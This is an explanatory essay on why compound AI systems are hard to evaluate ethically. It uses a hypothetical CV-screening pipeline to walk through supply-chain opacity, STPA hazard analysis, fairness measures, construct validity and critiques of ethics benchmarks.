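# Why complex AI systems are hard to evaluate ethically, and how evaluators try to do it

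## Systems made of many parts, and what it means to judge them ethically

Ethical evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking whether an AI system treats people fairly, respects their privacy and avoids harming them. For a long time evaluators mostly tested models, which are programs that have learned statistical patterns from data and turn an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as an estimate of default risk. The AI products people now encounter usually combine a language model (a model that produces text) with search tools, filters, ordinary software and people who act on the results. Most also have several makers. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces how organisations that once built a predictive model from start to finish came to rely on other people's data, models and services.

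### A hiring system in five parts

A hypothetical employer receives several thousand applications for its office jobs and uses a screening product to sort them. A document reader turns each CV, whatever its layout, into a standard record of jobs, dates, skills and qualifications. A retriever finds the criteria for the job in the employer's files. A language model receives the record and the criteria, and returns a score from 0 to 100 with a short explanation. A filter blocks any explanation that mentions characteristics such as age, religion or pregnancy. A recruiter then reads the scores and explanations and decides whom to interview.

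Each of these five is a component, meaning any part that shapes what the system does. The recruiter counts as a component, and so does a prompt, the written instruction that the language model receives with each application. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) points out that where one component ends depends on who is looking. To the employer, the document reader is a single component, while to the firm that makes it, it is a whole product with parts of its own.

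In a pipeline, the output of one component becomes the input of the next. The whole is a compound AI system, which *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) defines as a system that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to models, retrievers or external tools. The retriever here gives a language model documents from a collection before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Zaharia and colleagues report that by early 2024 the data company Databricks had found RAG in 60% of applications that use language models.

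The scaffold is the software around the language model that splits up the task, calls tools and passes text along. In the hiring system, the scaffold runs the same steps in the same order for everyone. If the vendor instead let the language model choose its next step, it might look up a former employer for one applicant and search for a portfolio for another. The system would then be an agent, meaning a language model in a scaffold that chooses and carries out actions over several steps. Some people use the term more loosely. *AI Hiring with LLMs* (Lo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real résumé screener much like the fictional one and calls each of its four stages an agent, though the stages run in a set order and the whole is closer to a pipeline.

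A configuration is one particular choice of model, prompts, retrieval, tools and settings. Even a small change to the settings can matter. In Lo and colleagues' system, the retriever scores each passage in its collection for similarity to the job query and fetches those that score at least 0.3. If that threshold were raised to 0.5, the language model might receive fewer criteria, so results from testing the first configuration may not fully apply to the second.

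Finally, different parties control different parts of the system. The employer wrote the criteria and pays the recruiter. A software vendor sells the product, wrote the retriever and the scaffold, rents the language model from an AI developer, and buys the document reader and the filter from two other firms. The firms and people who control these components make up the AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) treats such a chain as a network because influence can also run in a circle. For example, if the employer rewrites its criteria to match the people it hired last year, the system's past output becomes part of its input.

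### What ethical performance means

To judge the hiring system's behavior, an evaluator needs something to observe and a standard to compare it with. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) borrow a set of linked terms for this from safety engineering. A measure assigns a number to one property of a system or component. A criterion is the threshold that separates acceptable from unacceptable values. An unacceptable value can signal a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to people being harmed.

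Suppose 1,000 people apply, and 100 of them have taken parental leave. The employer interviews 180 of the 900 others, or 20%, and 8 of the 100, or 8%. The measure is the gap between these rates, 12 percentage points. If the employer has set its criterion at 5 points, the system is in a hazardous state. The harm falls on the qualified applicant who gets no interview. Someone has to choose and defend the figure of 5, because it doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Rismani and colleagues found that many published measures come with little guidance on how to do this.

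A group disparity is a difference between groups in outcomes or error rates, and an overall figure can hide it completely. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case in which a test set has 90 people from one group and 10 from another. The system is right about all 90 and wrong about all 10, so it is 90% accurate overall but useless for the smaller group.

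Some researchers want to evaluate a system's reasons as well as its behaviour. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) separates moral performance, the production of morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. This matters because a system that does the right thing for a bad reason may do the wrong thing in an untested case. The University of Alabama at Birmingham reports that its researcher May and colleagues from Google DeepMind and other universities, writing in *Nature*, call competence probably the best evidence of reliable moral performance at scale. That may well be right for a language model that gives moral advice, but it applies poorly to the hiring system, where only the language model and the recruiter could arguably have reasons. A document reader has no reason for dropping a line from a CV, but the applicant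 still loses the interview. For such a system, the usable notion is ethical performance, meaning how far its behaviour meets stated ethical criteria.

### Testing a part and testing the whole

A component test examines one part in isolation. The vendor could run the document reader on 1,000 CVs whose contents the vendor already knows, and count the wrong entries for each group of applicants. An end-to-end test follows the system from its input to its final effect. The evaluator puts applications through the whole system and records who gets an interview.

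Barocas and colleagues hold that tests of the whole system make it easier to find the disparities that will lead directly to harm, while tests of components make it easier to find what causes them. They also describe how a component test can mislead. A system that identifies faces can only work on a face that another system has already detected. If evaluators test it only on photographs where detection succeeded, the results leave out the people whom the detector missed. The same would happen if an evaluator tested the hiring system's language model only on CVs that the document reader had managed to process.

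Where the test takes place also matters. In a laboratory, the evaluator can check the scores but not how the recruiter uses them. The recruiter may ignore them, follow them without question, or follow them for only some applicants. Evaluators can observe this only by testing the system where it is used.

The argument for testing whole systems has grown stronger as products have become harder to separate into parts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for testing the cognitive abilities of AI systems, predicts that isolating the core model will become increasingly impractical, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work and the components may not separate easily. It recommends testing the system with its built-in tools, but acknowledges that access to any and all tools can make results harder to interpret. Neumann and Singh also point out that an audit of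 a finished application may detect that something happened without revealing how or why. An evaluator with only end-to-end results may know that parents get fewer interviews, but not what to fix.

### Complexity as the evaluator meets it

Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), studied accidents in nuclear plants, aircraft and chemical works, and concluded that they were hard to foresee because of how failures interacted, not how many parts the systems had. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry on the theory, describes this as interactive complexity, in which two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in ways that designers, procedures and training did not anticipate. An assembly line can have a great many parts without this kind of complexity, because a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. The accident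 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 involved four such failures. Operators could easily have handled any one of them. Together, the four produced readings that were correct but misleading, the operators acted on them as their training required, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of the book for people who work on patient safety, defines a system as complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. Similarly, a system is complex for an evaluator to the extent that she cannot predict its behaviour from what she knows of its parts, or cannot tell from its behaviour which part is at fault. Complexity is therefore relative to the evaluator. The same hiring system may be fairly simple for a vendor that can inspect every stage, but baffling for a regulator who receives only a list of scores.

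Suppose an applicant screened by the hiring system spent two years on parental leave and said so in her CV. The document reader's standard record has fields for jobs and dates but none for leave, so it stores two correct job entries with a gap between them. The retriever fetches the right criteria, including one that asks for continuous experience but excuses family or medical leave. The language model gets no information that the gap was leave, so it lowers her score. The explanation mentions a gap in employment, which the filter has no reason to block. The recruiter reads the low score and the sensible explanation and moves on. The applicant lost her interview because she took parental leave, even though every part of the system worked as its maker intended.

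Neumann and Singh name three properties of AI supply chains that make auditing difficult. The first, non-modularity, is present in the parental-leave case. They take the idea from Hopkins and colleagues, who compare modular parts to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined, and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. Hopkins and colleagues also state the idea formally. If r is what the document reader does to an application x, and m is what the language model does to the resulting record, then the score is m(r(x)). There may be a different pair, r′ and m′, with m′(r′(x)) = m(r(x)) for every application. In one pair, the document reader loses the leave; in the other, it keeps the leave and the language model penalises it. The two pairs need different repairs even though they produce identical scores. Neumann and Singh also use "non-modularity" to mean that a combination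 can have effects that none of its parts has alone. They accept that some supply chains are more like a salad, whose ingredients can be taken out whole. This is partly true of the hiring system, since anyone who can open the intermediate record will see that the leave is missing. Fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on new data, leaves no such record.

The second property, opacity, determines who can inspect the system. Each party generally sees only the components it manages. The employer sees scores and explanations, the vendor sees the records, and the firm behind the document reader may never learn what its records are for. Neumann and Singh note that publishing a model does not solve this, because the scaffolding around it can stay closed. Some connections may be unknown to everyone who would care about them. For example, if the document reader and the filter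 both rely on the same developer's language model, they may share blind spots, and their suppliers may not have told the vendor about the shared model.

The third is dynamism. Components, configurations and interactions change between versions and even between inputs. A scanned CV may pass through an extra text-recognition step that a typed one skips. Slightly different systems, in effect, assess two applicants for different posts. If an agent replaced the fixed pipeline, the sequence of steps would also vary from person to person, and an evaluator could no longer list the paths in advance. Neumann and Singh base their argument on concepts, illustrations and a survey of auditing practice. They do not measure how often interactions cause harm, which would be harder.

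Improving one part of a system can cause problems elsewhere. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) gave engineers the principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper starts with a single model with many inputs, where a change in the distribution of one input may shift the weight or use of all the others. It then extends the principle to chains, where a model may have adapted to a badly calibrated signal and a silent update that corrects the signal can disrupt the model. In the hiring system, suppose the document reader used to miss professional certificates set out in tables, and the recruiter had got used to interviewing everyone who scored above 60. The supplier fixes the fault, and applicants with certificates now score higher. Too many of them pass 60, so the recruiter raises the cut-off to 70. Applicants without certificates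 who scored between 60 and 70 are no longer interviewed, although their scores haven't changed. "Everything" is too strong here, since the new document reader leaves the language model itself unchanged. But the fix still affected other applicants through the recruiter's habit, which no component test would cover.

Dividing a system into parts can also help the evaluator. Lo and colleagues split their screener into stages partly so that recruiters could trace how a candidate got a score, which is difficult with a single call to a language model. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the average gap between the system's scores and those of human-resources professionals was 1.08 points for the single call and 0.90 for the staged version. This measures only agreement with human raters, and a system can agree with recruiters by sharing their prejudices. Still, someone could at least inspect the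 record that lost the parental leave. Perrow thought that accidents caused by interactions were rare, and that failures of a single component, which component tests catch, were vastly more frequent and preventable.

### From tested parts to an acceptable system

Because each firm can most easily test what it makes, an evaluator will often face an argument of this form:

1. The document reader, the retriever, the language model and the filter each passed a component test.
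2. The recruiter completed the employer's training in fair selection.
3. Therefore, the hiring system is ethically acceptable.

The conclusion does not follow without at least three more premises, which people who reason this way seldom state:

- Composition: if every component has the property in question, the system has it too.
- Match: the conditions of the tests are the conditions of use.
- Visibility: a failure that mattered would have shown up, in the tests or afterwards.

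Some properties of a system can be worked out from its parts. Zaharia and colleagues give the example of a system with 100 milliseconds to answer, of which the retriever gets 20 and the language model 80. Response times add up, but fairness has no such obvious rule, so whether fair parts make a fair whole must be settled by proof and experiment. The parental-leave case shows that this assumption can fail. It can also fail in the other direction, since one component may dampen or cancel another's fault, so a bad result on a component test does not by itself prove that the whole system is at fault.

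The match premise applies to inputs as much as to settings. If the AI developer tested the language model on tidy records that people had typed by hand, the test provides little evidence of how the model handles records with the leave missing. Even after a match is established, an update from the supplier of the document reader can be enough to end it.

The visibility premise has the least to do with the number of parts. The employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done in the job, so its only record of a wrongful rejection is a low score. The word "passed" in the first line of the argument raises a similar problem, because it assumes that the test measured what it was named for. Rismani and colleagues report that many existing measures do not do this reliably. An employer that used one language model, with no document reader, retriever or filter, would still have both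 problems.

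## Mapping the parts, their owners and the ways they can cause harm

Sound parts don't guarantee a sound system, so an evaluator has to find out how the parts affect one another. She can do much of this before running any test. She sets the system's boundary, lists the components inside it and who controls each, and traces how data moves between them. Then she names the losses she wants to prevent, works out which states of the system could lead to them, and looks for interactions that could produce those states. She will probably repeat these steps, because a hazard found late may show that the boundary was in the wrong place.

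### Accidents in which every part works

Most of this procedure comes from system safety engineering. Since the 1940s, engineers had used methods that treat an accident as a chain of events starting with a broken part or a human error. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different model, in which safety is an emergent property of the whole system, arising from the interactions among people, machines and their surroundings. In this model, an accident can happen even when no part is broken, if nothing in the system prevents or corrects a hazardous state.

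*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this tradition to AI. One of its examples is a model that helped to choose which American patients would get extra care. The model used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. It would have done the same harm even if it had handled costs perfectly. Its developers had worried about bias, but did not see that using cost in this way would introduce it.

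The AUC in the title is the area under the curve, a common score for how well a model separates two classes, such as patients who will and won't fall ill. Kroll and colleagues argue that such scores, like results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for fairness, bias or safety, are properties of components. An evaluator can determine these results from the model's inputs and outputs alone. Good results are necessary, but they do not assess the document reader that prepares the inputs or the recruiter who acts on the outputs. Using one large model to do the work of several parts does not solve this problem, because it only combines many components, inputs and human decisions into one.

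They accept that evaluators can define bias or robustness for a whole system too. They object to inferring a system's safety from a model's score, and they seem right. Their evidence, though, is a set of well-known disasters chosen to illustrate lessons. It shows that correctly working parts can combine to cause harm, but not how often they do.

### The boundary, the components and their owners

The boundary separates the system from its environment. Documentation from Eclipse, an open-source software foundation, calls it an arbitrary construct for the purposes of analysis, and quotes the advice of Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, to focus on the parts over which the designers have some control. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, give the example of a firm repairing a roof, which can put up fences on that roof but not on the neighbour's. They add that,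 in practice, the choice of boundary also depends on how much the analyst knows about each part and what regulations or policies require the analysis to cover.

For the hiring system, a sensible boundary runs from the employer's writing of the criteria to the invitation to interview. The training of the language model falls outside it, since neither the employer nor the vendor controls that. The vendor's choice of model falls inside. The evaluator can then list the components:

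| Component | Who controls it | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job criteria | Employer | The employer's experience of past hires | Requirements and exceptions |
| Document reader | Its supplier | The CV | A record of jobs, dates, skills and qualifications |
| Retriever | Vendor | The job and the employer's files | The criteria for that job |
| Prompt | Vendor | The vendor's design decisions | Instructions for scoring |
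| Language model | AI developer | Record, criteria and prompt | Score and explanation |
| Filter | Its supplier | Explanation | The explanation, or a block |
| Recruiter | Employer | Score and explanation | Invitation or rejection |

Five parties control these seven components, and none of them controls the whole path from CV to interview. The table also shows the fault in the parental-leave case. The employer decides that the system should excuse leave, and the document reader's supplier decides which fields the record has, but the employer's decision never reaches the supplier.

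### How effects build up along the way

To trace the data, the evaluator follows an application through the table and asks what each component adds, removes or changes. Neumann and Singh call the cumulative process a cascade. They describe five kinds of transformation that components around a language model can make:

- Augmentative transformations add information or abilities, as the retriever does when it supplies the criteria.
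- Behavioural transformations alter how the model processes information, as the prompt does.
- End-user contextual transformations bring in details about the person using the system, such as a recruiter's saved preferences.
- Restrictive transformations remove or suppress material, as the filter does.
- Presentational transformations change format or organisation.

The document reader puts every CV into the same format, which looks presentational, but it was restrictive for the applicant who had taken parental leave because the format had no place for her leave. This is a reason to classify a component by what it does to real records, and to check whether the classification differs between groups of applicants.

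Neumann and Singh illustrate the cascade with a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside AI service then classifies this as a mental-health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan. The plan goes to the company's server and then to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply suited to a crisis. The employee's passing remark about stress becomes a high-priority case with a formal report.

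The messages the database added were relevant, and a model given a crisis plan should write as if there were a crisis, so that model would pass a component test. The doubtful step was the outside service's judgement, and the added messages may have made a crisis look more plausible than the remark alone did.

This build-up from part to part is the component cascade. Neumann and Singh also describe a stakeholder cascade, which concerns who controls each part and what they can see. The outside provider might have set its threshold for customers who respond to an alarm with a friendly phone call, without knowing that this company files a report. The company could stop filing reports automatically, or the provider could raise its threshold, but neither can make the other's change. The chatbot example is invented, so evaluators can use it to learn what to look for, but not as evidence that workplace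 chatbots behave this way.

### Hazard analysis, step by step

A map of data flows shows where information goes, but not who could have prevented a bad outcome. Leveson and Thomas developed a four-step hazard analysis method for this, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

The analyst begins with losses, meaning the loss of anything that the people affected by the system value. Engineers first used the method for losses such as death and damage to property, but the definition is wide enough for ethics. *E-LENS* (2025), a proposal for checking AI systems against ethical requirements, names fairness as something a system can lose. A short list for the hiring system might be:

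- L1: a qualified applicant loses a fair chance at a job.
- L2: an applicant loses privacy.
- L3: the employer loses able staff.
- L4: the employer or the vendor loses its reputation.

From these the analyst derives hazards, each with a link to the losses it could cause:

- H1: the system scores applicants lower because they took family or medical leave (L1, L3, L4).
- H2: the system judges comparable applicants by different standards (L1, L3, L4).
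- H3: the system reveals personal characteristics to people who have no need to know them (L2, L4).

The second step is to draw a diagram of control. A controller is a person, an organisation or a program that can constrain something else. It acts through control actions and receives feedback on the results. It also has a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. Here the employer controls the recruiter through instructions, the vendor controls the language model through the prompt, and the recruiter controls which applicants go forward. The record that the document reader passes to the language model is data, not control or feedback.

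The rules for using a system can change who controls whom. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon give the example of a medical alert system that advises doctors. If a hospital requires doctors to use it, the system constrains their decisions and in effect becomes a controller. Likewise, if the employer orders the recruiter to reject everyone who scores below 60, the score controls the recruiter.

In the third step, the analyst asks how each control action could lead to a hazard. STPA gives four possibilities, and the table applies them to one action, the recruiter's correction of a score after reading the original CV.

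| How the action becomes unsafe | In the hiring system | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The recruiter leaves a low score alone although the record omits parental leave | H1 |
| The controller takes it wrongly | The recruiter raises scores only for applicants from firms she knows | H2 |
| The controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The recruiter corrects the score after filling the interview places | H1 |
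| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The recruiter checks low scores in the first week, then gives up as applications mount | H2 |

Each entry is an unsafe control action. In the fourth step, evaluators identify loss scenarios, which explain why each action might happen. The recruiter may leave the low score unchanged because she wrongly thinks the language model read the whole CV, a flaw in her process model. She may get no feedback that the record is incomplete. Or the employer may expect her to process 200 applications a day, which leaves no time to open the originals.

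Each scenario suggests a safety requirement. The vendor could have the screen show any text the document reader left out, and the employer could lower the daily target. The vendor could also tell the document reader's supplier whenever the criteria change. None of these requirements involves changing the language model, which an evaluator with only scores and explanations might have examined first.

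### What researchers found when they used STPA on AI

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a text-to-image product and compared it with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), an older method in which analysts divide a system into functions or steps and work out how each could fail. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such products, and analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with safety filters, and a filmmaker's use of the product for storyboards. At the three stages, they found 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions using STPA, and 22, 14 and 11 failures using FMEA. We can't use these totals to rank the methods, because the researchers did not try to list every unsafe control action or failure.

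Both methods identified a risk that the researchers had not seen in the literature. A filter that removes non-English text from the training data might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the product might serve artists from those groups less well. STPA also exposed problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might send them to the product team too late, and the product team might adjust the image model without seeing the results of the safety filters.

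Rismani, Dobbe and Moon extended the work to two medical systems. One predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies, and the other sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. In the sepsis case, they identified a hazard that an audit of the model alone could miss. Even when the model performs acceptably, a clinician may misread an imperfect alert or trust it too much. They concluded that the four steps work for AI with some changes. The most important change adds a type of loss scenario in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the system can do faster than its safeguards change.

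These results show that STPA can identify plausible hazards that a test of the model would not reveal, but not that these hazards matter most. Both teams checked their lists against published research, and Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also consulted experts, but neither study followed a product to see which hazards led to harm. The earlier study acknowledges that validation is hard when the failures have not happened yet. Leveson (2003) reported that STPA was more complete than fault tree analysis, another traditional method, but she was assessing a method she had invented. Rismani, Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 industry practitioners and concluded that STPA and FMEA could provide a suitable structure for ethical risk assessment. The interviews recorded first reactions to the idea, which are weaker evidence than experience of using the methods.

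### How a map goes wrong

A boundary that is too tight leaves out causes of harm. If the vendor draws it around the software, the analysis will include the missing field for leave but not the recruiter's daily target or the loop from last year's hires back to the criteria. A boundary can also be too loose. For the image generator, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found "use of the demo" too vague to tell whether anyone inside the boundary could control a given hazard, so they drew it around the creation and sharing of a particular storyboard, where the user controls the prompt and the decision to publish. An evaluator can use several boundaries for one system, as long as she records the control actions and feedback that cross them.

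One row in the list of components can also stand for several components. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content moderation service, which consists of a language model, further filters, review queues and layers of customisation. The filter in the hiring system could be just as complicated. If some blocked explanations go to human reviewers at the supplier, those people see applicants' personal details, and a map with one box marked "filter" would miss a route to H3. The evaluator can start with the components that could produce one of the listed hazards, rather than examining them all, and mark any she can't examine as unknown.

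An agent is harder to map because it chooses its tools at run time. An agent that has five tools and makes one to three calls could follow 155 different sequences (5 + 25 + 125). Neumann and Singh note that an agent might even discover and use a new service, which would make a list of components made in advance out of date. The evaluator can still map control by recording which tools the agent has permission to call, who grants that permission, and who can stop a run. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon think their approach would help with agents because it shows where people do and do not have control, but none of their three cases involved an agent.

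### Cost and judgement

One objection to this work is the time it takes. In the image-generation study, the lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours applying one method to one stage, so the three STPA analyses took roughly 30 to 36 hours, not counting the workshops and interviews. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, not a full analysis. That is a modest amount of time for a vendor whose product screens thousands of people, but a lot for a small employer that would have to repeat the work whenever a supplier changed something.

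Language models might do some of the hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses them this way and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards include unlogged model calls, reports issued with unresolved errors, and tampered descriptions that steer the analysis. A firm that automates its hazard analysis therefore saves hours but has another AI system to check.

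The dependence on judgement is harder to answer. Analysts decide what counts as a loss, where the boundary goes and who counts as a controller, and according to the image-generation study, results can differ drastically with the chosen scope. A vendor could leave L1 off its list of losses and analyse only the threats to its own reputation. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and compare their results. They also reply that a written list at least makes such an omission visible, so that others can challenge it. That helps only if somebody outside the vendor reads the list and can get it changed. Kroll and colleagues warn that safety documents can become rituals that satisfy a requirement without reducing any risk.

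Evaluators also use judgement to decide what to deal with first. STPA does not include an estimate of how likely a hazard is. In FMEA, evaluators score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. If the loss of parental leave scored 7, 6 and 8, its risk priority number would be 336 out of a possible 1,000. This number is less precise than it looks, because all three scores are opinions until someone measures how often the document reader drops leave and how many applicants lose interviews as a result.

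## Choosing what to measure

A hazard analysis gives the evaluator a list of things that could go wrong, but only opinions about how often they do. To measure this instead, she has to decide which number to collect, where in the system to collect it, and which values would be unacceptable. Rismani and colleagues connect these decisions in a chain: component, attribute, measure, criterion, hazard, harm. An attribute is an observable property of the component, and they define harm as an adverse experience in someone's life.

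### One chain from component to harm

For the hiring system, a chain for the parental-leave hazard could look like this:

| Link | In the hiring system |
|---|---|
| Component | The document reader |
| Attribute | How fully its records preserve what applicants wrote about leave |
| Measure | The share of CVs mentioning family or medical leave whose records omit it |
| Criterion | No more than 2% |
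| Hazard | The system scores applicants lower because they took leave (H1) |
| Harm | A qualified applicant loses a fair chance at a job (L1) |

For the measurement, the vendor runs 200 CVs that mention leave through the document reader. The record has no field for leave, so all 200 records omit it and the document reader fails.

That result doesn't show that anyone gets a lower score. To test this, the vendor could add the leave to the 200 records by hand and have the language model score both versions. Suppose the corrected records score 9 points higher on average, and 30 applicants rise above 60, the recruiter's usual cut-off. That would be evidence of the hazard. To establish harm, the vendor would also have to find out whether those 30 people were qualified and whether the recruiter would have interviewed them.

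A good result at the start of the chain is also inconclusive. If the supplier adds a field for leave, the omission rate may fall to zero, but the language model might then penalise the leave it can now read.

### What researchers have measured

Rismani and colleagues used the chain to sort measures that computing researchers had proposed. They looked for peer-reviewed papers that measure how well an AI system follows any of 11 ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy, dignity and sustainability. They tested 108 queries on two computing databases and kept 22, covering January 2017 to August 2023. They found more papers through citations and three experts, including a few from as early as 2011. At least two researchers voted on each of 1,618 titles and abstracts. The team then read 593 papers in full and kept 257, which together proposed 791 measures.

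The team recorded each measure's principle, component, attribute, hazard and harm, along with any criterion the paper gave. Two researchers coded the first 100 measures separately and compared their results, then coded the rest together. They acknowledge that the coding was partly subjective, so small differences between categories probably mean little. The large differences are harder to dismiss. Four principles account for about 90% of the measures:

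| Principle | Share of the 791 measures | Component that most of them assess |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 46.4% | Model or output (87.5%) |
| Transparency | 21.1% | Model or output (67.7%) |
| Privacy | 14.2% | Data or input (63.4%) |
| Trust | 10.6% | Interaction between user and output (96.4%) |

Across all principles, 57.3% of the measures assess the model, 42.6% the output, 25.4% the user's interaction with the output, and 16.2% the data or input. These shares add up to more than 100% because one measure can assess several components. A comparison of error rates, for example, might count under both model and output. The principles overlap much less, as only 23 measures fall under more than one. Few measures cover a full system, and most of those, such as total energy consumption, concern sustainability.

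A lost interview is an allocative harm, a loss of resources or opportunities. Of the 198 measures that Rismani and colleagues linked to this harm, 83.8% assess the model, but only 11.6% assess the data or input and 7.1% the user's interaction. An evaluator of the hiring system would therefore find far more ways to examine the language model's scores than the document reader or the recruiter.

The review found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a component-level measurement to a harm that users experienced. The HONEST score, for example, measures the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive language, not their effect on readers. The finding applies only to papers that propose measures, and the search could have missed follow-up studies of deployed systems, especially any in medical or legal journals. Still, an evaluator who uses a measure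 from one of these papers will not learn from the paper how much harm to expect at a given value.

She will often have to find her own criterion too, since only 26.9% of the measures came with one. Most of these criteria require some form of parity between groups or individuals, which is rarely feasible, so practitioners use rules of thumb. One is the 80% rule, which requires a disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. In the earlier example, the employer interviewed 8% of the applicants who had taken parental leave and 20% of the others. The ratio is 40% and the gap is 12 points, so the system fails both the 80% rule and the employer's own limit of 5 points. If the employer had a quarter as many interview places and filled them in the same proportions, the rates would fall to 2% and 5%. The ratio would still be 40%, but the gap would be only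 3 points, so the system would meet the employer's limit even though the groups' relative chances had not changed.

Most of the reviewed papers date from 2017 to 2023, and research on language models has grown quickly since. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, 46 of them from 2024 or 2025. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025), not to be confused with the similarly titled review by Rismani and colleagues, covers 445 articles from leading conferences. Both of these newer reviews concern language models, which already had more measures than AI systems for reading documents or recruiting.

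### Construct validity

A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures the concept in its name. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a failure in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system estimated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages paid during a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments fall in one window. The system would then overstate their monthly income as £2,000, even though it added correctly, and they could lose money they needed.

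*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels that help evaluators find such mismatches. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word like "fairness". The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things an evaluator can observe. The measurement instruments are the procedures that produce numbers, and the measurements are those numbers. In an earlier version of the paper, Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) observed that AI researchers appear to go straight from the background concept to the instruments.

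An evaluator who has not explicitly defined fairness could misread the 12-point interview gap. Suppose the employer takes fairness to mean that equally qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview, whether or not they took leave. The gap does not measure this, because it compares all applicants, qualified or not. If 20 of the 100 applicants who had taken leave were qualified, as were 450 of the 900 others, and the employer interviewed only qualified people, then it interviewed 40% of the qualified applicants in each group, so there is no gap between equally qualified applicants.

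The employer counts people as qualified only if they have ten years of unbroken experience, and someone could object that this definition already excludes people for taking leave. The employer and its critic could agree on every figure and still disagree about fairness. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are likewise about values, although they look technical. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to settle the definition separately from the instrument, partly so that people without technical training, such as the applicants, can take part.

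After choosing a definition, the evaluator still has to check the instrument, and she has no known correct fairness scores to compare its results with. Jacobs and Wallach recommend several indirect tests, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises. For content validity, she asks whether the measure covers all the relevant aspects of the concept. An interview gap, for example, leaves out what happens to applicants at the interview. For convergent validity, she compares the measure with another measure of the same concept, such as the change in score when leave is added to a record. For discriminant validity, she checks whether it also captures something else, such as length of experience. For predictive validity, she checks whether it predicts a relevant observable outcome, such as successful complaints.

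ETHICS, a widely cited set of test questions for language models, has problems of this kind. Some of its questions are supposed to test utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, point out that a model answers these questions by picking the more pleasant of two scenarios, although only some utilitarians equate well-being with pleasure. They relabelled 100 questions from each of three categories and disagreed with the original labels on 19% of the utilitarian ones. Among the questions on deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, 18% could be answered without ethical reasoning, by knowing what is physically impossible. The exact percentages are uncertain because they rest on two philosophers' judgements of small samples, but the objection to equating well-being with pleasure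 doesn't depend on the sample.

### The argument against ethics benchmarks

Better questions would fix many of these faults. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no set of questions could ever measure how ethical a system is. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A benchmark compares a system's answers with a ground truth, meaning a set of correct answers.
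2. A benchmark of how ethical a system is would therefore need morally correct answers.
3. Such answers exist only if moral realism is true, that is, if there are moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinions. They are useful only if people can discover them.
4. Philosophers disagree about moral realism, so AI researchers cannot take it for granted.
5. Therefore, researchers are not entitled to treat a benchmark score as a measure of how ethical a system is.

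LaCroix and Luccioni illustrate this with the Moral Machine, an online game that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A manufacturer could train a car to match the most common answers and advertise it as more ethical than its rivals. The car's score would measure only how closely its choices match the players' answers, and those answers don't establish what a car ought to do. And philosophers design such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories, not to have a right answer.

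These five steps show at most that the claim to measure ethics is unjustified. To show that measuring ethics is impossible, LaCroix and Luccioni argue that if moral realism is false, there is nothing to compare the answers with, and that if it is true, a benchmark will still fail because no dataset can cover the "long tail" of rare situations.

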